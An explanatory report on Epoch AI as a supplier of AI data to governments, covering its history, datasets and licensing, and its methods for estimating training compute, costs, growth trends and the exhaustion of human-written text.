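# Epoch AI as a supplier of data on artificial intelligence to governments

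## What Epoch AI is and how its data reaches governments

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that estimates how much computing power, hardware, data and money go into artificial intelligence (AI), and how capable AI systems are. It is based in San Francisco and publishes most of its work openly, as datasets, charts and short analyses. Governments and international bodies cite its figures, often in the absence of official statistics. Policymakers have also used its database of AI models when deciding which developers a rule should cover.

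### What developers know and governments mostly do not

A company that trains an AI model knows how many chips it ran, for how long and at what cost, but outsiders usually have to guess. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler argued in *AI leaders say they want transparency* (2026), an article for the statistics website Our World in Data, that developers already track the computing power behind each model and could release the figures whenever they liked. Most of the points on the site's chart of well-known AI models since 1950 are indirect estimates by Epoch AI, and some could be wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

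AI developers seem to be disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they reveal about their models and their business. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and computing power were among the topics companies revealed least about. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, since the team rewrote many of its indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. But some developers did disclose less. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies in the index, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025.

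The missing figures would help governments judge how much warning they will have of advances in AI. AI has improved partly because companies trained models with far more computing power and partly because researchers found better methods. More computing power requires chip factories, power plants and grid connections, which take years to build and which states can restrict. Better methods don't face these limits. Ritchie and colleagues note that if better methods drive most of the progress, capabilities could keep leaping ahead and leave governments little time to react. Without the developers' figures, outsiders can't tell with much confidence how much each cause contributes.

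Hardware poses a similar problem. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published when it began releasing estimates of chip sales, Epoch AI described the public data on the world's total AI computing capacity as fragmented and incomplete. Jaime Sevilla, the institute's co-founder and chief executive, said more generally in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that by default a few people close to the technology hold most of the information about it, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view.

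### From volunteer project to independent institute

Sevilla started a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020 and was surprised to find that nobody was systematically tracking trends in machine learning. According to *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (Henshall, 2024), he and a friend, Pablo Villalobos, spent their spare hours going through hundreds of academic papers and noting how much computing power and data each important model had used. When the work became too much for two people, Sevilla paused his doctorate and called for volunteers. In early 2022 the group published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which covered more than 100 models, along with its dataset.

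Epoch AI dates its founding to 2021 in a summary of its website and to 2022 in *For press*. Volunteers began collecting data in 2021, according to its *Making sense of AI*, and at a retreat in April 2022 they decided to form an organization and chose its name with the help of a Twitter poll. Their data was already circulating by then. According to the launch notice, *Announcing Epoch*, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, had featured the group's paper. At the time, the seven founders were still looking to hire two to four full-time staff.

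Epoch AI's aim at launch was narrower and more speculative than its present one. According to the launch notice, the founders wanted to clarify when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They intended their work for grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers. Epoch AI now describes its goal as improving society's understanding of where AI is heading, from a neutral standpoint. It still makes forecasts, but its datasets have become the part of its work that governments use most visibly.

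In its first years, Epoch AI was a fiscally sponsored project without its own legal entity, which meant that an established charity received its money and ran its administration. Its sponsor at launch was Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit. In early 2025, Epoch AI became an independent charity under US tax law, with its own board.

Epoch AI has grown steadily since its launch but is still small for an organization with this many official readers. Its *2022 impact report* lists 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time employees. Its impact report for 2025 lists 21 full-time staff, $10.3 million raised and $5 million spent (Epoch AI, 2026). In 2025 it released four new data explorers (interactive charts and tables built on a dataset), 40 newsletter issues and 38 "Data Insights", which are short analyses built around a single chart and designed to be easy to cite. But the number of longer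 reports and papers fell 30 percent to 14. A busy official is therefore more likely than before to see an Epoch AI number in a single chart with a takeaway, and to have to click through to find the method.

Epoch AI has continued to expand in 2026. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, advertised openings in research, design, product and communication (Stewart, 2026). The same month, the institute received a grant of $22.7 million, more than twice what it raised in 2025.

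### The basic terms

Much of Epoch AI's data consists of counts of arithmetic operations. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed as the number of these operations it performs each second.

Suppose a developer discloses that it trained a model on 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 45 days. An H100, a chip designed for AI work, can perform at most roughly 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. Multiplying the number of chips by this speed and by the number of seconds in 45 days gives a maximum of about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Chips never run at their maximum speed for weeks, so the estimator has to assume what fraction of it they achieved. At 40 percent, the estimate is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

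That assumption is a weak point, and Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the size of the model and of its training data when it knows both. When it knows neither those sizes nor the hardware, it may infer a figure by comparing the model's test scores with those of other models. Epoch AI grades its estimates, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces the grades. Each grade stands for a 90 percent credible interval, a range that the estimator believes has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of about 30. The interval for a speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP therefore runs from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27.

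Several other words recur in the data:

- A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, usually a word or part of one. Researchers measure the size of a text dataset in tokens.
- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models.
- An H100-equivalent expresses a stock of mixed chips as the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users*, for instance, the unit measures how much computing power developers use, which can differ from how much they own because many of them rent.

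Epoch AI defines "notable" and "frontier" in more than one way. It can select a model as notable for advancing the state of the art, or for its high citation count, historical importance, wide use or cost. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, part of the dataset's documentation, sets the thresholds at 5,000 citations for "highly cited" and a million monthly users for wide use, and lets staff add models at their discretion. *AI Models*, the page that hosts the same dataset, sets the citation threshold at 1,000.

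A frontier model is generally one that was among the most capable or most compute-intensive at its release. In its charts, Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top 10 by training compute when it came out, but Epoch AI's *Downloads* describes the frontier file as holding the top five. Someone may simply have forgotten to update a page. Still, a growth rate for "frontier models" depends on which models are included, so an official who quotes one should check which definition it uses.

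### The datasets and their license

As of late November 2026, Epoch AI offers data on the training compute, size and cost of more than 3,700 AI models, along with benchmark results for leading models and specifications for over 180 types of AI chip. Other datasets cover the manufacturing capacity that goes into those chips, their sales, the countries that import them, the companies that own them and the developers that use them. Epoch AI also tracks large data centers using satellite images and permits, and lists over 500 GPU clusters, which are groups of AI chips networked to work together. It keeps records of AI companies' revenue, funding and staff, and of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its other data include polls of Americans on their use of AI, metadata from the ChatGPT histories of 5,000 survey panelists, and counts of software vulnerabilities and of research papers that acknowledge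 AI help. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced the newest hardware dataset, on chip imports, in *The Epoch Brief* in November.

Coverage varies within the largest of these. Epoch AI runs an automated weekly search for new models, and staff add others by hand. Prominent releases usually enter within days or weeks, but obscure ones can take months. Language and vision models since 2018 are the best covered, while the period before 2010 had only 215 entries in June 2026.

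Anyone may download, copy and republish the data under a Creative Commons Attribution (CC BY) license, as long as they credit the source. A ministry can put an Epoch AI series in a white paper without a contract or permission. It doesn't have to tell Epoch AI, so the full extent of official use is hard to know.

### Four routes to officials

Direct citation is the most visible way Epoch AI's data reaches governments, because a reader can look up the figure and see how the official document used it. The Dutch government cited Epoch AI's work in its national vision on generative AI, published in January 2024, when the institute was less than two years old. Epoch AI's list of its notable mentions of 2025 includes a US Federal Reserve note on AI competition among advanced economies and the International Energy Agency's report *Energy and AI*.

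Governments also get Epoch AI's data second-hand, through publications that officials already trust. Our World in Data rebuilds its charts from Epoch AI's files. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, bases its section on notable models on Epoch AI's dataset. The institute names policymakers first among the readers it wants to serve. This reuse brings the data to many more people, but some of the information about uncertainty can be lost. When Our World in Data colors its chart by the source of each figure, it uses one color for developers' own numbers and another for Epoch AI's estimates, so an estimate good to a factor of 3 looks the same as one good to a factor of 30 unless the reader checks the grades in the notes. An official who finds the same trend in the AI Index and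 on Our World in Data may also mistake it for two independent findings when both come from one dataset.

Governments can also pay Epoch AI for advice. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, commissioned it to study trends in computing power. Epoch AI gave the agency a short private report on its strategic questions and published the data it collected for the project. Epoch AI's other government clients include the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the EU AI Office. It sells one-hour calls with a senior analyst and longer projects, on topics that include checking claims about a model's training compute. It prefers work it can publish but makes exceptions, for example when a government consults it on a sensitive subject. In those cases, outsiders cannot check what the analysts told officials or whether it matched the public data.

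Lastly, Epoch AI gives governments unpaid briefings. In 2025 it briefed members of the US Congress at a conference on AI that the Aspen Institute organized for them, and separately briefed congressional staff and the UK government's AI directorate. Its list of the year's events also includes the first meeting of the UK's AI Energy Council. It is unclear how much these conversations changed anyone's mind. Epoch AI's evidence of its influence is mostly testimonials from people at think tanks, grantmakers and AI companies, which it published in the same report where it asked for another $3 million in donations. The more useful testimonials are specific. For example, Philip Fox of the KIRA Center recalled that a report on Germany's computing strategy relied heavily on the GPU cluster data and informed conversations with senior German policymakers.

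### The rule against policy recommendations

Epoch AI does not lobby, and as an institution it takes no position on what governments should do about AI. On its *Funders* page, which discloses its donors and clients, it also declares itself neutral on whether advancing AI is good for the world, a question on which its staff disagree. This neutrality lets officials in opposing camps cite the same number without seeming to endorse anyone's program. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch AI that people in federal policy circles in Washington do not suspect it of "motivated reasoning", though this is another testimonial that Epoch AI chose to publish.

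The rule allows Epoch AI to point out what a policy would lead to, as well as publish figures. Epoch AI gives the example of laws that place duties on developers whose models exceed a certain amount of training compute. It might estimate how many developers such a threshold would cover, and add that keeping the number small will require raising the threshold. This statement is conditional, but a legislator who already wants a narrow law will take it as advice, and one who wants a broad law will take it as a reason to leave the threshold alone. It remains neutral as long as the estimate is sound and the analysts would publish it whichever side it helped. It is harder to be neutral in choosing which consequences to estimate, since a count of the firms a law would burden and a study of the harms it might prevent would push the same debate in different directions.

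Epoch AI encourages its employees to offer personal opinions, including on policy, so an official may hear a recommendation from an Epoch AI analyst that the institute itself would decline to make.

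## How fast the computing power used to train AI models is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A White House report has quoted its growth rates, and forecasts of AI progress to 2030 build on them. Epoch AI calculates these rates by fitting a line through its estimates for individual models, so they depend on which models are in its database and how accurately an outsider can estimate each model's training compute.

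### What the AI Models database contains

A model can enter the database if reliable documents show that it exists, if it learns from data and if someone actually trained it. Epoch AI marks some of these models as notable. A model can qualify through its citations or monthly users, by setting a record on a recognized benchmark, or by costing more to train than both $1 million (in 2023 dollars) and 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far. A recognized benchmark needs 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. When a developer releases a model in several sizes, Epoch AI favors the version that used the most compute.

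Many entries in Epoch AI's database of models are incomplete. *Records*, which documents the database's fields, lists 3,731 models as of November 2026, including 1,128 notable ones. Epoch AI has a parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model) for 64 percent of all the models, training compute for 38 percent and training cost for 6 percent. Only 63 models have a standard figure for utilization, the share of the chips' maximum speed that goes into useful training. Nearly half the entries include notes on the evidence or the arithmetic, so a reader can often redo an estimate.

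Epoch AI gives each model one confidence label, which applies to its training compute, parameter count or training data size, whichever is least certain. This is usually compute. For example, the developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported using one chip for one week but left out the number format, which could change the compute estimate by a factor of 4. Epoch AI cites this as the kind of ambiguity that can lower a label from "confident" to "likely". Its chart marks speculative entries with a small question mark. Epoch AI tied the labels to 90 percent intervals only in June 2024, according to its *Changelog*, so labels in older copies of the data may mean something else.

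Another field shows where each compute figure came from. Either the developer reported it, or Epoch AI worked it out from the model's size and data, its hardware, its cost or its benchmark scores. Some entries list several sources, and Our World in Data counts a figure as the developer's own if "reported" is among them.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the arithmetic behind the institute's preferred method, counting operations. For each token of training text, the model first makes a prediction, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

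Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If a developer trained a model on the same data more than once, Epoch AI counts every pass. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, it counts only the parameters in use.

The other method is the one behind the earlier example of 30,000 H100s:

Training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × training time

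Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of peak speed, because chips have to wait for data from memory and from each other. Developers rarely report their utilization, so Epoch AI often uses a value from comparable models.

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024, for anyone to try both methods. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and the company trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Counting the operations gives:

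6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total, though it may well have used the same formula.

For the hardware method, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that covers the whole Llama 3.1 family, gives 30.84 million hours of H100 time for the 405B model. This figure already combines the number of chips with the training time. NVIDIA puts the H100's peak speed at 989 trillion operations a second in BF16, the number format in which Meta measured its utilization. Meta achieved 38 to 43 percent of that speed, depending on the setup. With 41 percent, its figure for 16,384 chips and text of ordinary length, the estimate is:

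(3.084 × 10^7 hours) × (3,600 seconds per hour) × (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware estimate is about 19 percent higher. Part of the gap probably arises because the first formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another. NVIDIA's count for Llama 3.1 405B is about 9 percent above the formula, assuming training sequences of 8,192 tokens. The rest may be time when the chips were running but making no progress, since Meta logged more than 400 interruptions. The hours on the model card may also cover stages of training that the operation count leaves out.

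A gap of this size doesn't matter for most policy purposes. An outsider who knew the hours but had to assume a utilization of 30 to 50 percent would have estimated between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a range well within the factor of 3 that "confident" allows. The methods also agree for the previous generation. Epoch AI's notes on Llama 2 70B give 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from the hardware and 8.4 × 10^23 from counting operations.

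When Epoch AI has only a model's benchmark scores, it estimates the training compute from other models whose compute is known. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to those models and finds the compute that matches the score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known values and estimating them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third too low, and for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 times the true value.

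### Grok 4 and the cost of training

Few developers disclose as much as Meta did. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run in Epoch AI's data, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 13 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. It warns that both the hours and the FLOP rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

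The two figures are hard to reconcile. At peak BF16 speed, 246 million H100-hours would supply 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so a total of 5 × 10^26 implies a utilization of 57 percent. This is above Epoch AI's usual range and well above what Meta achieved. One possible explanation is that some of the training used FP8, a less precise number format in which an H100 runs twice as fast. With only BF16 and ordinary utilization, the same hours would supply between 2.6 and 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 would still be very large, but even the first digit of the 5 × 10^26 estimate is uncertain.

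Epoch AI puts the cost of the run at $490 million and gets there in two ways. The simpler one is to multiply the H100-hours by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The other uses a method from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, a study by Epoch AI and Stanford University. A company that buys chips can use them again after a training run, so the full purchase price would overstate what the run cost. Cottier and colleagues instead charge the run for the value that the chips lose while they work on it:

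Hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and the factor 0.32 comes from the rate at which newer chips make older ones less valuable, which they put at 28 percent a year. A chip that costs $40,000, including its share of servers and networking, loses about $1.50 of value for every hour of training. Electricity adds to the cost, perhaps $25 million to $62 million for Grok 4.

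Both methods give a cost of $490 million, but both start from 246 million H100-hours, so their agreement supports only the price per hour. If the number of hours is wrong, both costs are wrong by the same proportion.

Which cost figure an official should use also depends on its purpose. Cottier and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million to train by their method, while the hardware cost $800 million to buy. The first figure is better for judging whether a model can earn back its cost, and the second for judging how much capital a newcomer would need. Neither includes staff or experiments. For four models they studied in more depth, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, staff costs, including shares in the company, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total development cost. They also assumed that all of development took between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final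 training run.

Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to the training costs of 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at release. Costs rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using rental prices gave a similar growth rate, 2.5-fold, but costs about twice as high. The growth rate depended more on whether Google's own chips were included. These chips had no market price, so the team had to estimate their production cost, and excluding them raised the growth rate to about threefold a year. At 2.4-fold a year, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Grok 4 cost about half that in mid-2025.

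Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, now shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. This fits its other figures fairly well. If compute grows fivefold a year and chips deliver 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, spending has to grow about 3.4-fold a year.

### What the trend studies found

Researchers estimate all of the growth rates in the same basic way: they plot each model's training compute against its release date, on a scale where each step up means ten times as much compute, and fit a straight line. The slope gives the factor by which compute grows each year.

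*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with the improvement of computer chips, though that estimate is based on only 19 models. Between 2010 and 2022, it doubled every 5.6 months, or grew about 4.4-fold a year, based on 98 models. The trend line fitted to those 98 models accounts for 70 percent of the variation in their compute.

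Sevilla and colleagues also identified a separate group of very large models, beginning with Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled only about every ten months. The evidence for this trend is much weaker because it rests on 16 models, which the team chose by intuition before finding a statistical rule that matched the choice. They acknowledged this and said they were not confident in the distinction. Earlier studies had found very different doubling times from smaller samples. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found 3.4 months using 15 systems, and Alex Lyzhov found more than two years for 2018 to 2020.

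In 2024, Sevilla and Roldán repeated the analysis for Epoch AI with 333 estimates. They replaced the old definition of very large models with a new one that covered models in the top ten by compute at release. They calculated their intervals by redrawing the sample at random many times and refitting the line each time. These intervals reflect the scatter between models, but not errors that affect a whole group of estimates in the same direction.

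| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 3.8–5.3 (95%) |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Epoch AI | Top 10 of all models | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Epoch AI | Top 10, without two AlphaGo models | About 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| Epoch AI | Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 |
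| Epoch AI | Top 10 language models | Mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |
| Epoch AI | Top 5 language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 4–6 |

The growth rates given as "4x since 2010" and "5x since 2020" don't show that growth has sped up, because the first covers all notable models, including many small ones from universities, and the second covers only the largest language models. The studies can't rule out an acceleration among notable models, but at the frontier, growth among the top ten seems to have slowed around 2018. Sevilla and Roldán tentatively suggest that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computers available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

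Growth in the computing power used to train language models also slowed. These models started far behind other kinds of AI and grew very fast until about 2020, when the largest of them caught up with the frontier. The 9.5-fold rate mostly reflects this catching up, so it would be a poor guide to future growth.

The difference between fourfold and fivefold annual growth compounds quickly. Over five years, fourfold growth multiplies compute by about 1,000, fivefold by about 3,100 and sixfold by almost 7,800. A forecaster who uses only the central estimate therefore hides a lot of uncertainty, even if the interval from 4 to 6 is right.

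Sevilla and Roldán checked their growth rates against known models. Starting from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, they calculated how much compute the largest model should have used by the time GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Fourfold growth a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP, and fivefold gives 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25. The match is reassuring, but it is not a real forecast, because GPT-4 was already in the data that produced the rates. Rates based only on models from before GPT-3 ranged from about threefold to sevenfold a year, which gives a much vaguer prediction.

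Developers have scaled up by using more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, based on the durations of 38 of the largest language models. Runs can't keep getting longer forever, because at some point a developer does better to wait for improved chips and methods. Epoch AI thinks this could slow growth after 2027 unless developers compensate with more chips. Chip supply may also limit growth. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so if the computing power used in record training runs grows fivefold a year, those runs will need a rapidly rising share of new chips.

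### The choice of models

The growth rate for frontier models depends little on how many models are counted as frontier. Sevilla and Roldán varied the cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20 and found growth of between 5.2- and 5.4-fold a year for 2010 to 2024. Epoch AI's documentation is inconsistent about whether "frontier" means the top five or the top ten, but this probably makes little difference to the long-run rate.

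Other choices have a bigger effect. Under their 2022 definition of large models, the same data would give 3.7-fold growth instead of 5.3-fold. The trend since 2018 also depends heavily on whether it includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems from 2017 that learned the board game Go by playing huge numbers of games. Growth is 4.2-fold without them and 3.3-fold with them. Sevilla and Roldán had a decent reason for leaving them out, since most of the two systems' compute went into simulating games and few modern models work that way. Still, a robust trend shouldn't change this much because of two models out of hundreds.

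The 2024 study did not list training cost among its criteria for notable models, but Epoch AI now does. This adds models to the sample because they used a lot of compute, so a new trend estimate could show faster growth even if developers hadn't changed their behavior. Epoch AI also acknowledges that smaller models are less likely to meet the criteria or to have public documentation. The trend is best read as describing prominent models rather than all models.

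### Missing data from the leading companies

A more serious weakness is that the companies whose models matter most for the trend often disclose the least. In its mid-2025 list of large models, Epoch AI based its GPT-4 figure on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it had benchmark scores and a remark by the company's chief executive that training cost "a few $10M's". It estimated the figure for Claude Opus 4 mostly from how much larger the model was likely to be than earlier Claude models. The list has no figure for several models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

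The benchmark method is least useful for the newest models. Better training techniques let a developer reach the same score with less compute, so a curve based on older models overestimates the compute used. "Reasoning" models such as o1 also do extra computation when they answer a question, which raises their scores without adding to training compute. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for these models. This avoids some bad estimates but leaves gaps at the recent end of the trend, where a few values can strongly affect the slope.

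Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, show how large the uncertainty can be. In its mid-2025 list, Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the model's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. For a study of OpenAI's spending, it instead assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent utilization, the low ends of both ranges give about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends about 5.6 × 10^26, or about two to nine times the benchmark estimate. The hardware estimates seem more credible because they are based partly on satellite images of the data center and don't depend on the assumption that GPT-4.5 used its compute as efficiently as other models.

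Less data is available for 2026. Epoch AI's September summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, so no 2026 model had a higher published compute estimate. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have passed 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then, more than six times Grok 4's total. Perhaps nobody has trained such a model, or perhaps someone has and outsiders can't tell. The summary may also be out of date, since the data center it lists as the world's largest is smaller than the one on Epoch AI's November dashboard.

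Epoch AI is still updating the database, most recently on November 24, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. It has also tested how quickly 2026 models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 respond to long inputs. Anyone with access to a model can time its responses, but those times don't show how much compute was used to train it. An official who quotes fivefold growth in late 2026 has better evidence for the years up to mid-2025 than for the past year.

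### Whether more compute still means better models

Growth in training compute is useful to governments mainly as a sign of how fast AI is becoming more capable. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, weakened that link. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that it was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor, despite being better at many useful tasks. Each earlier GPT generation had been about 100 times larger than the last. Continuing this pattern would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

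Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI found a better use for its compute. Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text (pre-training) and then refine it for particular kinds of work (post-training). Until 2024, most used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training techniques for reasoning then let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can now get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

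Epoch AI thinks OpenAI ran out of time to apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, which could have produced something better still. Post-training takes many experiments and specially designed data, both harder to manage with a large model, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5's weakness in coding as "a big disaster".

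Like GPT-5, most of the best models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, by Epoch AI's estimates. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied the compute of the largest models by more than 50 over the same period. The two rates can both be right because the largest models were often not the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, was larger than most of its rivals but didn't clearly outperform them. A government that wants to know how fast leading models are improving would therefore do better to look at their test results than to infer progress from the largest training runs.

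Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large part of the budget. By one estimate, developers could scale up post-training tenfold every four months, though Epoch AI thought they could keep up that pace for little more than a year. It said the prediction could fail if, for example, good training data ran short. The reasoning is plausible, but checking the prediction requires reliable figures for both models, and the estimates for GPT-4.5 alone differ by up to a factor of nine.

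Deciding what to count is also getting harder. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 covers only the final training runs, not the experiments before them. The compute used in OpenAI's flagship training runs fell during 2025, but by Epoch AI's rough estimates, the company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

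## The forecast that AI will run out of human-written text

Larger training runs need more text as well as more computing power, and the supply of human-written text is limited. In Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) forecast that language models would exhaust the supply of high-quality text before 2026. In a rewritten version with the same main title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected language models to exhaust it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

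"Using all of it" means training one model on as much text as the whole stock contains. Later models could still train on the same text, but developers could no longer improve them simply by adding more human-written text.

### How Epoch AI estimates the stock of text

Nobody publishes a count of the world's web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred one from Google searches. They chose 100 words, from common to rare, and measured how often each appears in RefinedWeb, a large collection of web pages. They then searched Google for each word and recorded the number of results. If a word appears on one page in 10,000 in the collection and Google reports 25 million results, Google's index should hold about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

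Google's result counts are unreliable. For the same words, the counts Google supplies to software were about twice as high as those on its website, and Villalobos and colleagues used the higher ones. Google's index also doesn't seem to have grown over the past decade, although the number of people online has. The researchers suggest that dead links may cancel out new pages, that Google may hold its index to a fixed size, or that their sources miss growth outside the West.

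Epoch AI then multiplies the number of pages by the average amount of text on each. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives Epoch AI's result for the indexed web as 510 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,000 a page. A sample of 1,000 cleaned pages from RefinedWeb averaged only about 640 tokens, so much of the 510 trillion is probably menus, notices and other text that a developer would throw away.

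Epoch AI adjusts the raw total in two ways to estimate what it calls the effective stock. It removes text that is too poor to train on, and it allows for repetition, because developers can train a model on the same text several times without much loss. Repetition expanded the estimate by a factor of 2 to 5, according to *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI's post summarizing the paper. The resulting estimate of the effective stock is 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

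These figures imply that between 12 and 30 percent of the indexed text is good enough to use. They also imply that only 60 to 150 trillion of the 300 trillion tokens are distinct, and that the rest are repeats.

### How the date follows

Epoch AI projects demand in two ways and combines the results. One projection simply extends the past growth of training datasets, about 2.4-fold a year. The other starts from the expected growth in training compute and asks how much text a developer would need to make the best use of it. For a given amount of compute, a model performs best with about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Putting this into the formula for counting operations gives:

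Training compute ≈ 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

The need for text grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, datasets grow about 2.2-fold a year, close to the historical rate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that AI developers will be using the full stock of human-written text by 2028, with an 80 percent probability that this happens between 2026 and 2032.

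A simple calculation, starting from Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, comes close to the same date. If the stock stays fixed, the time until a dataset reaches it is:

Years = log(stock ÷ current dataset) ÷ log(growth per year)

A stock of 300 trillion is 19 times Meta's dataset. At 2.4-fold growth, reaching it takes 3.4 years, which leads to late 2027. Other growth rates and stocks give these dates:

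| Growth of datasets per year | 100 trillion tokens | 300 trillion tokens | 1,000 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Early 2028 | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| 2.4-fold | Late 2026 | Late 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 2.8-fold | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |

The lowest rate comes from the 2022 paper. The highest matches another Epoch AI estimate, quoted by Stanford HAI, that datasets double every eight months. At the middle rate, even a tenfold error in the stock moves the date by less than three years, because exponential growth quickly uses up the extra text. Errors in the Google counts behind the date therefore matter less than they might seem to, provided that growth continues.

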